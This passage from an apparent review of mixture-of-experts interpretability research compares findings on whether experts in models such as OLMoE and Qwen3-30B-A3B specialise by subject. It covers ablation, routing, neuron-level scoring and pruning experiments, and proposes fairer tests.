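Blocking the experts for time and places had clear effects. Blocking the other two had almost none because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert is too weak a comparison, since the router uses only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts per token and a random one would almost never be active. Blocking another active expert would have been a fairer test.

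These experts are also atypical. The model has only about 80 million weights, and an expert with a single neuron is closer to the neurons discussed in earlier sections than to the experts in OLMoE. When Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the experts, they judged only about 15 per cent to have one clear meaning and 65 per cent to be moderately mixed.

### Claims at different levels of detail

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern units and functions of different sizes. Suppose an expert closes brackets in LaTeX. The router would choose it more often on mathematical text than on news, so the method of Bandarkar and colleagues could list it as a maths expert, while the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues could describe its actual operation. Zeroing it on a random token, the kind of test Engmann and colleagues ran, would usually have no effect because most tokens are not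 followed by a closing bracket. Removing it with 15 other maths experts might harm both maths and code, since code also needs closing brackets, and the group would fail the selectivity rule of Salomone and colleagues.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a neuron-level account of how an expert can be both preferred for a subject and shared by many. In six mixture-of-experts models, they scored every neuron on each kind of text:

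score = √(sum over tokens of (*p* × *a*)²) × ‖*w*‖

Here *p* is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, *a* is the neuron's activation, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of its output weights. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. The top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer were compared across samples of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share about 6 per cent.

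Part of the overlap arises because similar texts use the same experts. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert had the same number of selected neurons, but chosen at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so similar texts also share neurons within experts. Experts contained neurons for several kinds of text, but the router tended to send each kind to the experts that held a larger share of its neurons. Routing records therefore contain information about subjects, but experts do not correspond one-to-one with subjects.

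The score is still based on activity, but a pruning experiment suggests that it identifies neurons the model needs. Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the neurons in the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, without retraining it. When they used eleven kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, the model solved 4 per cent of the problems in a test of short Python programs. When they used only the five kinds that involve generating text, it solved 66.8 per cent. The choice of neurons therefore matters greatly when half are deleted, unlike the choice of one expert at one token in OLMoE's early layers. Zhou and colleagues did not report a comparison with deleting neurons at random.

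Herbst and colleagues describe most experts as having one narrow function, while Lasy and colleagues find many unrelated functions in each. Both studied OLMoE, so scale alone does not explain the disagreement. Ablating an expert on passages that match its label, and then on other passages that activate it, would show how much of its importance the label captures.

The other disagreement concerns Qwen3-30B-A3B and Command A+. Languages and tasks use clearly different experts in one model and largely overlapping experts in the other, but no team has applied the same ablation test to both. Salomone and colleagues could run their ablation test on the expert sets that Bandarkar and colleagues identified, choosing experts separately in each layer. If removing the language experts didn't impair maths performance, and removing the maths experts didn't impair language performance, separate routing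 would indicate separate function in at least that model.
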